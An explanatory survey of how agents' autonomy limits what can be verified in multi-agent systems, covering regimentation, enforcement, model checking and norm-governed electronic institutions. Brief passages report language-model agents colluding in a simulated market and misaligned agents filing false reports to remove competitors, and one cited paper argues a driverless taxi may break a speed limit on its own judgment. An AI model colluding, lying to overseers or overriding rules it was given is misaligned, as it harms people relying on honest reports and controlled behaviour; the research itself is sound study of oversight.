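# How agents' freedom to act and reorganise affects what can be guaranteed about a multi-agent system

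## What is delegated, what is guaranteed, and why the two conflict

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that share an environment. Each agent has goals, takes in some information about its surroundings, and chooses its next action without waiting for an instruction. Designers use such systems when conditions change faster than anyone can plan for, as in a factory where machines break down mid-shift. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the design what the group will do.

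*From Procedures, Objects, Actors, Components, Services, to Agents* (Briot, 2021) calls the conflict between delegation and guarantees a "classic dilemma". Designers gain flexibility by delegating initiative to the agents, which decide at run time what to do, with whom, and in which role. Designers also want to guarantee that the system stays operable, meaning that it does not get stuck, keeps out of forbidden states and can still reach its goals.

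### Decisions that move to run time

Briot reaches the dilemma through the history of programming. Since the first version of Fortran, language designers have kept postponing the decisions about which code runs and which parts of a program communicate with each other.

In early Fortran, the programmer picked the next piece of code by its line number. Pascal had named procedures, but each name still stood for one fixed piece of code. In Smalltalk, an early object-oriented language, an object is a bundle of data and the procedures that work on it. When an object receives a message, the kind of object determines which procedure runs. The programmer may not know which object will be there, so the choice is made at run time, which is called late binding. With agents, the choice comes later still. It depends on the agent's goals and knowledge as well as on the message, and an agent may act without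 receiving a message. Briot places agents within a quest for "ever late binding".

The links between parts also became easier to change. An object stores its reference to another object in its own data, so a programmer has to rewrite it to make it address two objects. Software components keep their connections outside themselves, so the programmer only has to add a connector. Services can find their own partners while running. An electronic travel agency, for example, can search a directory for a flight service and a hotel service. Agents can address a role instead of a program, so a message to "the broker" reaches whichever agents currently hold that role. The set of roles may also change during a run, as it does in Briot's example of a robot football team that switches to a more defensive strategy.

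Components have typed interfaces, so a tool can check that they fit together before anything runs. Multi-agent systems give up some of this typing in exchange for links based on shared knowledge and social organisation, which Briot considers more ambitious and therefore harder to verify. Each decision moved to run time leaves a checker with less information beforehand.

### Two drawbacks and their remedies

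Two decades earlier, Jennings (2000) made the case for agents in *On agent-based software engineering* and, unusually for an advocate, also set out their problems. Jennings defines an agent as a self-contained computer system, situated in some environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously there to meet its design objectives. Autonomy separates agents from objects, because an agent can refuse a request, whereas an object's public procedure runs whenever another object calls it.

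Manufacturing shows the benefit most clearly. Standard practice was to draw up one schedule for the whole plant, typically for a day, but plants rarely kept to it because machines failed and operations overran. In the agent version, each part on the line has an agent that negotiates with the machines' agents, so they can rearrange the work as soon as a delay occurs. Jennings credits such systems with higher throughput and greater robustness but gives no figures, and concedes that no quantitative data showed agents to be better than other methods.

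The case against giving agents this freedom is hard to fault. First, their interactions are unpredictable. Agents decide at run time which of their goals require help, whom to ask and when, and those decisions depend on their internal state, their view of the environment and their place in the organisation. The other agent may then accept the request, refuse it or negotiate. Second, interacting agents can produce collective effects, known as emergent behaviour, that no study of the individual agents would reveal. Such effects may be the purpose of a market simulation, but they are a defect where an engineer needs predictability.

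Jennings lists three ways designers deal with this problem: they use interaction protocols whose properties they can analyse formally, adopt rigid organisational structures fixed in advance, or limit how much the agents may interact. Many designers combine these methods. All three work by removing some of the freedom that was the reason for using agents, and Jennings acknowledges that they "also limit the power of the agent-based approach".

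### Degrees of delegation

How much freedom an agent has depends on how the designer delegates the task. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) describes a scale with two extremes. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and the contractor only executes it, as in "take this parcel to Mill Lane on the 9.40 bus". In open delegation, the client names a result and the contractor has to find the plan, as in "get this parcel to her by noon". The client can also let the contractor judge when to act ("if it is the case, do this"). The client may check the result itself, delegate the check to the contractor or a third agent, or leave the result unchecked.

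Falcone and Castelfranchi treat open delegation as often necessary, because clients lack the local and up-to-date knowledge needed to specify a task fully. But the more an agent can plan and choose, the less literally it obeys, and the more likely the client is to get something other than what it expected. Even a well-meaning agent may ruin a shared plan by improving its own part without regard to the others. And when a client delegates only part of a plan, and does so openly, there can be no single participant who knows the full plan and could check it in advance.

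Autonomy also has several dimensions. *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation* (Schillo and Fischer, 2004) builds on Castelfranchi's work to separate autonomy over information, planning, goals, resources and authority, among others. An agent that joins an organisation may come to depend on others for resources and still do all its own planning. Agents' freedom therefore has to be assessed one decision at a time.

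The same distinctions have returned with language-model agents. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a task as closed to the extent that someone has already specified what makes an action valid, and open to the extent that this must be settled during the work. What is unsettled may be the meaning, evidence, method or authority. An agent told to "sort out the refund" may not know which refund is meant or whether it has the right to pay one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which takes its concept of delegation from Castelfranchi and Falcone, finds that current AI systems divide work among sub-agents, but in a "hard-coded and highly constrained" way. By that description, most of them are near the closed end of the scale, and the paper aims to move them away from it.

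### Rules at a train station

A designer who delegates openly can still set rules. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues use a simulated train station to explain how in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*. The same example will also illustrate the other basic terms.

The travellers are agents. "Passenger", "inspector" and "driver" are roles, which are positions with duties, permissions and powers that any suitable agent can take on. A norm states what an agent in a role must, may or must not do. For example, a passenger must not stand on the platform without a ticket. The organisation is the explicit description of the roles, their relations and their norms. It stays the same when one inspector replaces another. If the station's managers change it while the trains are running, say by giving drivers the power to check tickets, they reorganise. The station is also an open system, because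 people unknown to its designers enter and leave.

Gates that open only for a ticket make it impossible to break the platform norm, an approach called regimentation. Under the alternative, enforcement, passengers can walk straight onto the platform, and the station fines those it detects without tickets. Dastani and colleagues point out that regimentation "drastically decreases agent autonomy", while enforcement works only for violations that the system can observe. Some software platforms for building electronic institutions, as researchers call systems of this type, rely on regimentation alone.

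*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that regimenting everything is not the safest option, because designers can write constraints for every situation only in small, controlled environments. One of its examples is a driverless taxi that breaks the speed limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency. A hard limiter would have prevented the taxi from speeding. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) adds that even norms written carefully in advance tend to lose their relevance in an open system that runs for a long time.

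Enforcement has its own weakness because some agents can choose to break a norm and accept the penalty. Kampik and colleagues distinguish between agents that are unaware of norms and agents that are norm-aware. Something external has to keep the unaware agents in line. Norm-aware agents may weigh a norm against their goals, the penalty and the odds of getting caught, and whether the norm holds then depends on how they weigh these factors.

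Dastani and colleagues use both devices in one short program. It tracks whether a passenger is on the platform, whether they are in the train, and whether they have a ticket. The passenger starts outside with no ticket and can buy a ticket, enter the platform, or board. The platform norm is under enforcement, so being there without a ticket is a violation that brings a fine of ten euros. The train door has a gate, so being in the train without a ticket is a special type of violation that can never occur. The system works out the state that an action would produce and blocks the action if the special violation would appear there.

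### Three kinds of guarantee

"The station works" is too vague to test. Operability becomes testable when we split it into statements about runs, which are sequences of states that the system passes through. In temporal logic, G means "always" and F means "eventually"; A in front means "on every run" and E means "on some run". In the definitions taught at the University of Edinburgh, AG p is true in a state if p holds at every point of every run that starts there. AF p is true if every such run reaches a state where p holds, and EF p is true if at least one does.

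Safety properties state that nothing forbidden happens. For the station, AG ¬(train ∧ ¬ticket) means that on every run, the passenger is never in the train without a ticket. A condition like this, meant to hold in every state the system passes through, is an invariant.

Liveness properties state that something required eventually happens. AF train means that every run puts the passenger in the train sooner or later.

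The remaining kind, reachability, means that a goal stays within reach. AG EF train means that whatever state the system has reached, some continuation still leads to the train, though the passenger may never take it. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives the example "it is possible to recover from any fault". Such statements concern the branches open at each point, including those the system never follows, so, as Tripakis notes, they are not about single sequences of events. This makes reachability a natural guarantee to ask for when agents are free, since a designer can often promise that an agent will be able to finish its task, but much less often that it will finish.

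### Checking every run, or watching one

Model checking tests such statements automatically. An engineer models the system as a set of possible states and the transitions between them, and writes the property to be checked in temporal logic. The model checker explores every state the system can reach. It either confirms that the property holds or reports that the property fails, usually with an example of a run that violates it.

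The station program is small enough to check by hand. Leaving the fine aside, its three facts allow eight combinations, of which the passenger can reach six: outside or on the platform, each with and without a ticket; in the train with a ticket; and in the train and on the platform at the same time. The last state is a mistake in the example. The program lets a passenger enter the platform whenever they are not already on it, even if they are in the train. The mistake is harmless here, but it is easy to miss when reading the program, and an exhaustive search would find it.

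The two combinations out of reach are the ones with a passenger in the train and no ticket, so the safety property holds. Liveness depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook. If the passenger has to take some available action at every step, they can buy and then enter, or enter and then buy, and after that only boarding is left. Every run ends in the train. Now let the passenger wait:

| Property | In symbols | Passenger must act | Passenger may wait |
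|---|---|---|---|
| No riding without a ticket | AG ¬(train ∧ ¬ticket) | holds | holds |
| No standing on the platform without a ticket | AG ¬(platform ∧ ¬ticket) | fails | fails |
| The passenger boards eventually | AF train | holds | fails |
| Boarding stays possible | AG EF train | holds | holds |

The station's rules are the same in both columns. One more option for the passenger was enough to lose a guarantee.

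Safety and liveness properties also fail in different ways. A finite run is enough to refute a safety property, as TU Graz (2023) explains in its course on model checking. For the platform norm, the run needs only one step, in which the passenger enters without a ticket. Refuting a liveness property takes an infinite run that ends in a loop, such as one where the passenger stands outside for ever.

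A model checker verifies only the model, so the model must include everything the agents might do. When nobody knows a passenger's program, the engineer must allow for every action the station permits. If the passenger were certain to buy a ticket first, the platform norm would also hold, even without a gate.

Runtime verification does not need a model of the agents. A monitor checks each event in an actual run against a formal rule as it occurs. The language of Dastani and colleagues has this built in, since the system reapplies its violation rules after each action. A monitor can check agents whose code is secret or too complicated to analyse, and it only has to check one run, however many others were possible.

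A monitor can check fewer kinds of property, though. It can detect a breach of a safety property, and can prevent one if it has the power to hold an action back. It cannot refute "the passenger boards eventually" from any finite record, because the passenger might still board later. Engineers get round this by setting a deadline, since "boards within ten minutes" has failed if the passenger has not boarded after ten minutes. A deadline does not help with reachability, because the record of one run contains no information about the runs that did not take place. A monitor therefore needs a model to tell whether a goal can still be reached.

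### What freedom costs in numbers

Model checking gives the stronger result, but people settle for weaker ones because a system can have too many states to check. If n agents each have k local states, the system has kⁿ joint states in the worst case, where every combination can occur. Ten passengers with six states each have up to 6¹⁰ joint states, or about 60 million, and twenty have up to about 3.7 × 10¹⁵.

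This is the state explosion problem, which Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, calls the number one problem in formal verification, still unsolved, although the situation is much better than it was forty years earlier. Teaching notes from the Chennai Mathematical Institute list the main ways of coping. A checker can store large sets of states compactly, leave out variables that do not matter to the property, treat different orderings of independent events as one, or split the problem into smaller ones. It can also search only up to a fixed number of steps, which is often practical, but finding no error then gives no assurance about longer runs.

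Letting agents choose their actions also increases the number of possible transitions. If a designer fixes which of ten agents acts next and what it does, each joint state has one successor. If any of the ten may act next, and each has three actions to choose from, a state has up to 30 successors. If all ten act at once, it has up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

Reorganisation enlarges the states, because the structure can now vary. Ten agents that may each take any of four roles can arrange themselves in about a million ways. A checker may have to combine each arrangement with each of the 60 million joint states, giving about 63 trillion combinations. In an open system, the number of agents, n, is not fixed. No general procedure can settle such questions for every number of agents, though researchers have solved special cases.

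Jennings's remedies reduce these figures. A strict protocol leaves fewer actions at each step, a preset structure reduces the million arrangements to one, and limits on interaction let a checker examine parts of the system separately. But these restrictions can also block agents from their goals when something happens that the designer did not expect. Suppose the station's only ticket machine breaks down permanently. A passenger without a ticket can still walk onto the platform, but the gate at the train door will never let them through, so AG EF train is now false. If the station replaces that gate with a fine, the passenger can board without a ticket, which makes AG EF train true again but AG ¬(train ∧ ¬ticket) false.

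## A fish-market auction in which agents cannot break the protocol

In the station example, a gate at the train door made one violation impossible. The electronic fish market checks every message an agent sends and blocks any that break the protocol. It is an early example of an electronic institution, a system where agents written by strangers can interact only through moves a designer listed beforehand.

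The original market is in Blanes, a fishing town in Catalonia where Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute used to have its offices. The institute's researchers took the local auction as their model. Noriega (1999), in *Agent Mediated Auctions*, argued that a fish market sets prices but also has conventions that determine who may trade, how sellers present and deliver the fish, how people must behave in the hall, and what happens to the commitments they make in public. Noriega proposed similar restrictions for software agents, with a "governor" to make each agent keep to them.

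Fish auctions of this kind follow the Dutch protocol, in which the price falls quickly until a buyer bids or the house withdraws the lot. *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) describes auctions in which the price falls by four steps a second. The winner may take all or some of the boxes in the lot, and any left over go into another round. Cuni and colleagues connected an electronic institution to the computers of real auction houses, so that buyers' agents could bid in several ports at once, alongside the people in each hall.

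### Messages, scenes, routes and norms

In *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, Arcos, Esteva and colleagues divide an electronic institution into four parts. The first combines a shared vocabulary of permitted messages with a list of roles. Agents can act in the institution only by sending messages, so rules about messages cover everything they do there. Visiting agents take external roles, such as buyer. Only the institution's own staff agents can fill internal roles, such as the official who admits buyers.

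The second part is a set of scenes. A scene is a meeting with a fixed protocol, which the designer draws as a graph. Each node is a state of the conversation, and each arrow is labelled with a message that moves the conversation to its next state and the roles that may send and receive that message. An arrow can also have a condition, for example that each bid in a rising auction must exceed the last.

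A network links the scenes and determines which roles may move from one to another. In the MASFIT network, a buyer's agent must first gain admission to the federation of auction houses. It then visits a scene with information about the houses, and must gain admission again at each house where it wants to buy.

The last part consists of norms, which attach later duties to earlier messages. For example, an agent whose bid wins must pay the seller the amount it bid.

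The agents still decide which lots they want, in which ports, and how much they will pay. MASFIT narrows even this freedom, because a buyer's agent must send its price to a staff agent, which bids for it once the falling price reaches that level. In one run that Cuni and colleagues monitored, three agents chose prices of 12, 12.5 and 10 euros for the same lot in Tarragona and left the bidding to staff agents.

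### How the software refuses illegal messages

Esteva, Rosell and colleagues designed AMELI, the program that runs these institutions, for visiting agents that may be self-interested, faulty or fraudulent (*AMELI*, 2004). AMELI gives each visiting agent a governor, which is the only part of the institution the agent can communicate with. Each running scene has a scene manager that tracks its current state.

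To make an offer, a buyer's agent sends a message to its governor, which forwards it to the scene manager. The scene manager checks whether the message matches an arrow leading out of the current state and meets any condition on that arrow. If the message passes, the scene moves to its next state, and the message goes to the other agents' governors, which deliver it. If it fails, the sender is told that the action has failed, and the scene stays in its current state. In an example from a commodity market, the scene manager rejected an order from the buyer BIGWire for 0 units at 18 euros because it broke a condition in the specification.

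This is regimentation applied to a whole protocol. Agents can attempt anything, but only legal moves have an effect. AMELI needs no information about how an agent works, and the agent may use any programming language as long as it can open a communication channel to its governor. The guarantee depends on AMELI's code being correct and on a communication layer that delivers messages reliably and in order.

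### Admitting a buyer in five states

Before anyone runs an institution, its designer can check the specification for dead ends. In 2002, Huget, Esteva and colleagues, in *Model Checking Electronic Institutions*, showed how to do this automatically, with the fish market's buyer-admission scene as their first example. A buyer sends a login and password to the buyer admitter, a staff agent, which accepts or denies the request. The scene has five states:

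| State | Situation | Legal messages and where they lead | May a buyer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | Scene opens | Buyer requests admission → W1 | No |
| W1 | Request awaits an answer | Admitter accepts → W2, or denies → W3 | No |
| W2 | Admitter has accepted | Buyer makes a new request → W1, or admitter announces closing → W4 | Yes |
| W3 | Admitter has denied | Buyer makes a new request → W1, or admitter announces closing → W4 | Yes |
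| W4 | Scene has closed | None | Yes |

The designer writes this scene in ISLANDER, a specification language with a graphical editor. A tool called trans turns the ISLANDER text into a program in MABLE, a language for describing multi-agent systems, and adds a set of claims to check. The MABLE compiler translates the program and claims for SPIN, an established model checker that explores the possible runs. Trans then reports any problems back to the ISLANDER editor.

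MABLE can describe agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, but the translation does not use them. It produces a single agent with one variable, which holds the state of the scene. When several arrows lead out of a state, the agent picks one arbitrarily. Huget and colleagues explain that at this stage they "only check the structure of the scenes and not the agents".

That is a sensible place to start for an open system. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) explains that MABLE can handle only finite, closed systems, whereas the fish market is open to programs that nobody has seen. As at the station, the model covers every legal move, and it has the same five states however complicated the buyers' programs are. This works only because AMELI blocks every illegal move.

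The number of states in a protocol can still grow quickly. In the second example, a shutdown scene, three staff agents must confirm that they received the closing message. They may answer in any order, so the scene needs a state for each of the eight combinations of answers received so far, plus one at the start and one at the end. With ten staff agents, the same design would need 1,026 states.

### Claims that the checker should refute

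The designer wants to know whether the scene can still end properly from every state. In the notation introduced earlier, this is the reachability property AG EF exit. SPIN cannot check it directly, because its logic describes what happens on every run and has no symbol for "on some run". Huget and colleagues therefore turn the test round. For each state, trans claims that exit is impossible, and the designer hopes that SPIN will find the claim false. For W1, the claim is:

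AG (W1 → AG ¬exit)

In words, on every run, once the scene has been in W1, it never ends properly. SPIN can refute this by finding a single run that passes through W1 and later ends properly. Two short runs refute all five claims. The run W0, W1, W2, W4 refutes the claims for every state except W3, and the run W0, W1, W3, W4 refutes the claim for W3. If SPIN cannot refute a claim, the protocol has a fault. Either the state is a dead end, or no run reaches it and the claim is vacuously true.

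A refutation proves that an exit exists on at least one run through the state. Here that also proves that exit is always possible from that state, because the model records nothing except which state it is in. This might not hold in a model that recorded more. If the model also recorded whether the admitter had crashed, SPIN would still refute the claim about W1 by finding a run with a working admitter, even though a buyer waiting for a crashed admitter could not leave.

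The test does not show that agents will ever take the exit. A buyer with a wrong password can keep asking and the admitter can keep refusing, so the scene can alternate between W1 and W3 forever. Huget and colleagues mention that a designer might add the stronger claim that W2 always eventually leads to W4, but they give no result for it. The table shows that this claim fails, since a new request can always take the scene back to W1. The admitter may also not answer, which leaves the scene in W1, where only the admitter has a legal message and the buyer may not leave.

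Stalls of this kind do happen on the platform. *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* (Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu, 2010) describes an institution built to correct database records. Each correction scene needed an expert and an author, both drawn from the same limited pool of user agents, and a dispatcher agent had to find or create missing participants. With a pool of five and a new record every ten seconds, the system stalled after about twelve records. Five experts had filled the pool, and each was waiting in a separate scene for an author. Another five scenes had no expert.

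The stalled scenes ended only when a 200-second time limit expired, and their corrections then counted as failures. Every agent had followed the protocol. The fault was in the total number of agents the scenes needed, which checking one scene at a time cannot detect. Time limits are the usual precaution. The double-auction scene that Arcos and colleagues describe has one so that it can finish even if nobody makes an offer, but the buyer-admission scene has none.

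### Whether agents can meet their obligations

Obligations link one scene to another, so a designer has to check them across the whole network. A buyer who wins in the auction room may have to pay in another room, and a badly designed network might offer no route there. *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) defines a test for such conflicts. It covers integrity norms, which forbid certain combinations of messages, and obligations, which require certain messages to follow others. An institution is norm-consistent if at least one complete dialogue through its scenes breaks no integrity norm and leaves no obligation unfulfilled.

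The procedure takes a path through the scenes, fills in values for the variables in its messages, such as the buyer and the price, and checks the result against the norms. It is guaranteed to finish only if each variable has a finite set of possible values, and even then the work can grow exponentially.

As with the exit test, passing means only that a good outcome is possible. One good dialogue is enough, even if nobody incurs an obligation in it. An auction could therefore pass because of a dialogue in which no one bids, even though its winners had no way to pay. ISLANDER covers part of this gap with a separate check that agents can reach the scenes where their obligations fall due.

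Winning agents can still choose not to pay. While the institution runs, each governor keeps a list of its agent's obligations, adding a debt when the agent makes a winning bid and removing it when the payment message goes through. But a governor can only block messages. It cannot produce one that its agent refuses to send, and Ceballos and colleagues confirm that the platform cannot force an agent to act or to move to another scene. Regimentation therefore secures safety properties, such as "no bid of zero units", much better than liveness properties, such as "the winner pays". To secure liveness properties, a designer needs sanctions, as in systems whose rules agents can break.

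### Strangers, side deals and surprises

This approach is attractive mainly because its guarantees do not depend on who joins. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested that idea in a different system, a simulated settlement where a central ledger accepts or refuses every act the inhabitants attempt. They wiped agents' memories mid-task, fed them false information, and replaced their decision-making with a language model. Five properties specified in advance held in every run, including that the ledger refuses each invalid act with a reason and never accepts the same work twice. The ledger refused all 5,455 futile attempts by agents that believed the false information.

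However, the amount of work the agents completed varied widely and at times collapsed, which fits the pattern of strong safety and weak liveness. The experiment had only three runs per condition. Marsden and colleagues stress that none of the agents was looking for a way around the ledger, so the experiment is better evidence about confused agents than about hostile ones.

A hostile agent may not need to break any rule to do harm. Two buyers can agree by telephone not to bid against each other, and their agents will then send only legal messages. *Institutional AI* (2026) brings electronic institutions into research on language-model agents and examines whether firms run by such models collude when they repeatedly choose how much to produce. A protocol that permits each quantity separately does not prevent this collusion. Designers can study such behaviour by simulating the market with different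 populations of agents, as Arcos and colleagues recommend, but the results hold only for the populations they try.

The market has trouble with events that its designer did not foresee. Suppose a buyer's agent wins a lot and then learns that the fish has spoiled. A person in the hall could complain to the auctioneer, but the agent can do so only if the designer has added complaints to the vocabulary and allowed them in a scene. Otherwise the scene manager rejects the message. Esteva and colleagues made this easy to fix, since AMELI can load a changed specification without new code, but only the designer can change it.

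## A resource-sharing institution in which agents can break the rules

The software behind the fish market can block a bid of zero units, but it cannot make a winning buyer pay. Any institution that requires its members to do things, rather than only forbidding them, has this problem. In *Model Checking Norms and Sanctions in Institutions*, Viganò and Colombetti use a small resource-sharing institution to work out what a designer can still prove when agents can break the rules.

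The agents in this institution share a set of resources, and each resource has one holder at a time. An agent that wants a resource sends a request to its holder, who may accept. Accepting gives the holder the power to hand over the resource, and the requester becomes the new holder once the holder does so. The agents decide whether to ask, whether to accept, and whether to hand over a resource they have promised. The last of these decisions causes most of the difficulty.

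### Powers and duties

Viganò and Colombetti wrote the institution in FIEVeL, the Functions for Institutionalized Environments Verification Language. The language's basic unit is the status function, a position, such as holder, auctioneer or owner, that an agent has only because a community recognises it. A status function can give the agent powers and obligations. It is similar to a role, but Viganò, in *A Metamodel for Verifying Institutions*, considers it broader because an agent can own something without belonging to any organisation.

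FIEVeL separates two kinds of rule, following the philosopher John Searle. Constitutive rules make an act possible. In the resource institution, one such rule makes a "giveResource" message count as giving the resource if the sender holds it and has accepted a request for it. Regulative rules govern how agents should use their powers, for example by requiring a holder to give the resource within a set time after accepting a request. The norms in the train station example were regulative.

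An agent that lacks the power to act can still send the message, but the message has no effect, whereas an agent that has the power but not the permission brings about the full effect and commits a violation. Viganò and Colombetti (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Institutions*, show how this difference can change the outcome of a Dutch auction, the falling-price kind used at the fish market. Suppose two customers accept the same price but only one has enough credit. If customers without credit lack the power to bid, the system registers one bid and the auctioneer sells the goods. If a norm merely forbids them to bid, both bids count, and the auctioneer has to restart at a higher price even though only one customer could have paid.

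### Accepting without giving

The designer of the resource institution would like two properties to hold:

AG (accept → AF requester holds the resource)

AG (accept → AF holder gives the resource)

The first means that on every run, whenever a holder accepts a request, the requester eventually has the resource. The second means that the holder eventually gives the resource. They look interchangeable, and at this stage both fail.

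A single run is enough to refute these claims. In it, a member asks for a resource, and the holder accepts but then does nothing as time passes. This can happen because the constitutive rules give the holder a power without compelling the holder to use it.

The FIEVeL model checker finds such runs by translating the rules into logical formulas and computing the transitions they allow. The fish market's admission scene had five states regardless of who the buyers were, but a FIEVeL model needs a fixed number of agents. For the Dutch auction, Viganò and Colombetti counted 64 reachable states with three agents and 550 with six, so the number roughly doubled with each extra agent. Checking every property took at most 0.04 seconds. At that rate of growth, twenty agents would produce about nine million states, which is still manageable. The larger limitation is that a property proved for six agents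 might not hold for seven.

### Adding a deadline

The obvious fix is a norm that obliges a holder to give what it has promised. In FIEVeL, a norm has three conditions, which set when it starts to apply, when an agent has fulfilled it and when an agent has violated it. This norm starts to apply when the holder accepts a request. The holder fulfils it by giving the resource, and violates it if the clock ticks twice before it does so.

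The duty begins with the acceptance, not the request, to avoid a fault in a published trading institution that Viganò examined. There, a customer's request obliged the merchant to send the goods, but the merchant could cancel this obligation by sending a refusal. The checker flagged the fault, since an obligation that its bearer can cancel at will does not bind anyone. Viganò fixed it by making the request create only a duty to answer, and a positive answer create the duty to deliver.

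With the deadline in place, Viganò and Colombetti ran the check again, and both properties still failed. The norm is correct, but it only classifies runs as legal or illegal and does not remove any. The run with the idle holder is therefore still possible, though it now contains a violation.

### Runs on which agents comply

The designer can, however, ask whether the rules would produce the right outcome if agents followed them. For this purpose, Viganò and Colombetti define versions of the temporal operators that consider only compliant runs. The ordinary operator EG p means that on at least one run, p holds at every point. If N is a set of norms, the restricted version is:

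EG_N p = EG (no norm in N is violated ∧ p)

In plain words, there is at least one run on which p always holds and nobody ever breaks a norm in N. The other restricted operators follow from this pattern. For "eventually", the definition works out as:

AF_N p = ¬EG_N ¬p ∧ EF_N p

This means that no compliant run avoids p for ever, and that at least one compliant run reaches p. The second condition is needed because contradictory norms might leave no compliant runs at all, and any statement about "every compliant run" would then be vacuously true.

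The designer can put every norm in N, only the deadline, or only the norms that bind one agent, and so can test what happens when some agents comply and others do not. If N is empty, the restricted operators are the same as the ordinary ones.

A failed check on compliant runs points to a fault in the rules, because no agent has misbehaved. Viganò and Colombetti found one in their Dutch auction, whose norms came from an earlier formalisation by other researchers. They asked whether every run ends in a sale, a withdrawal of the goods or a violation, and expected the answer to be yes. The checker found a run that never ends:

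1. Two customers bid at the opening price. Because their bids collide, the auctioneer must raise the price.
2. Nobody can afford the new price, so the auctioneer must lower it again.
3. The same two customers bid at the opening price, and the cycle repeats.

The auctioneer fulfils every obligation on this run, and the customers are free to bid whenever they have the power to. No sanction could break the cycle, because no one has broken a rule. The designer would have to change the norms, perhaps to require drawing lots after a second collision.

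### A sanction that transfers the resource

Compliant runs are only part of what can happen, so the designer also needs to deal with the rest. In FIEVeL, a sanction is a rule that grants or removes status functions when an agent violates a norm. The sanction for missing the deadline cancels the outstanding request and makes the requester the new holder. Viganò and Colombetti then checked the two properties a third time, over all runs:

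| Rules in force | Requester eventually holds the resource | Holder eventually gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Powers only | fails | fails |
| Powers and deadline | fails | fails |
| Powers, deadline and sanction | holds | fails |

One of the two properties can now hold without the other. A holder that keeps its promise gives the resource to the requester. If the holder breaks its promise, the requester still gets the resource when the deadline passes, but the sanction transfers it without the holder ever giving it.

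Viganò and Colombetti do not report whether the first property holds when only compliant runs are considered, but this result implies that it does. The sanction has no effect until a holder misses the deadline, so every compliant run of the old institution is also a run of the new one, where the requester always ends up with the resource. At least one compliant run exists, because a holder that has accepted can give the resource.

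The guarantee in the third row does not depend on deterrence, because it holds even if the holder does not care about losing the resource. A fine like the one at the train station would have left both properties false, since a holder could pay it and keep the resource it had promised. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, similarly divide useful sanctions into those that restrict what an agent may do in future, such as a ban or a fine, and those in which the institution acts on the agent's behalf, such as paying its bills from a deposit. They warn that a designer cannot guarantee the effect of a sanction on every agent that might join, because different people program the agents.

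In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) likewise writes that institutional sanctions in general "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls".

When a sanction doesn't prevent agents from breaking a rule, a designer can still calculate the sanctions they would incur. In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan attach a limit on sanctions to the temporal operators. With their logic, a designer can check that an agent has some way to reach its goal without incurring any sanctions, or that no agent can reach a forbidden state without incurring more than a given number of them. In the resource institution with a fine, the checker could confirm that a holder cannot keep a promised resource past the deadline without being fined. It could not show whether the fine is high enough to change the holder's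 mind, because the model has no information about how the holder weighs the fine against keeping the resource.

The sanction in the resource institution also works without error. The system detects each missed deadline from its own clock and message record, and the transfer follows automatically. Many institutions have to rely on other agents for this. FIEVeL can describe an officer with the power to punish violations and a duty to do so by some deadline, but the officer is another agent and might not use that power. Grossi and colleagues compare this to a chess match in which a committee supervises the referee who supervises the players. The chain of supervision has to end either with automatic enforcement or with a supervisor whose failures nobody punishes.

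Relying on members to report each other is also risky. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents filed false reports to get competitors removed.

### Duties that a system cannot regiment

The property that still fails in the table led Viganò and Colombetti to claim that, for some norms, the designer cannot choose between regimentation and enforcement. They were replying to Grossi and colleagues, who had presented the two as alternative ways to implement a norm, with the choice depending mainly on convenience. For instance, a postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making each courier wait while the customer opens the parcel, but this would slow the service.

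Their argument starts from human rules that require a particular agent to perform a particular act. A system decides which messages take effect, so it can regiment a prohibition by withdrawing the power to perform the forbidden act. To regiment an obligation, it would have to make it impossible for the agent not to act. Like a governor at the fish market, the system can block messages but cannot make an agent send one, because the designer of an open system does not control the agents' programs.

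The institution could instead perform the act itself. García-Camino (2007), in *Ignoring, Forcing and Expecting Concurrent Events in Electronic Institutions*, proposes a rule language with "forced" events, which the system treats as having happened even if no agent acted. In the paper's bank example, customers normally have to request each transfer, but if one of a customer's accounts is overdrawn and another has enough money, the bank moves the money automatically and charges a fee.

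Viganò and Colombetti accept that this is an effective way to update an institution's records, but object that it replaces the regulative rule with a constitutive one. In their example, a norm requires agents to answer every yes-or-no question. A designer can easily regiment this norm by making silence count as "yes", but regimentation is impossible if only a message from the agent counts as an answer. Similarly, the second property would hold if accepting a request counted as giving the resource, but the holder would then lose the interval between promise and delivery, and the human rule may not permit that.

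The reply succeeds more often than their wording suggests, because most people who want a rule about giving care about who ends up with the resource, and the sanction secures that. Even tax payment, which Grossi and colleagues offer as an example of a norm that nobody can regiment, can be partly regimented. Many countries deduct income tax from wages before the employee receives them, so the employee cannot withhold that part. This does not work for cash that a customer pays directly to a plumber, because nobody else handles the money first.

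The reply fails in two situations. In the first, the institution does not control the resource. Making the requester the holder of a file on the institution's own server can also give it access, but if the resource is a lorry in the old holder's yard, the sanction changes the register and does not move the lorry. The property "requester holds the resource" is still true in the model, because holding there means only that the register names the requester.

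In the second, the value of the act depends on who performs it. If a system records "yes" for an expert who has not replied, it still does not have the expert's opinion. Consent and testimony are similar, since an entry that someone else makes in the agent's name does not serve the rule's purpose.

Ghoroghi extends the first difficulty to rules about physical states, using buildings as the example. Suppose a flat must stay above 18 degrees. A controller can refuse every command that a model of the building predicts would make the flat colder, but a broken window can still lower the temperature. Blocking commands therefore regiments only the commands. Ghoroghi concludes that a refusal must always leave the building under a tested fallback program, and that monitoring must continue after the system permits a command.

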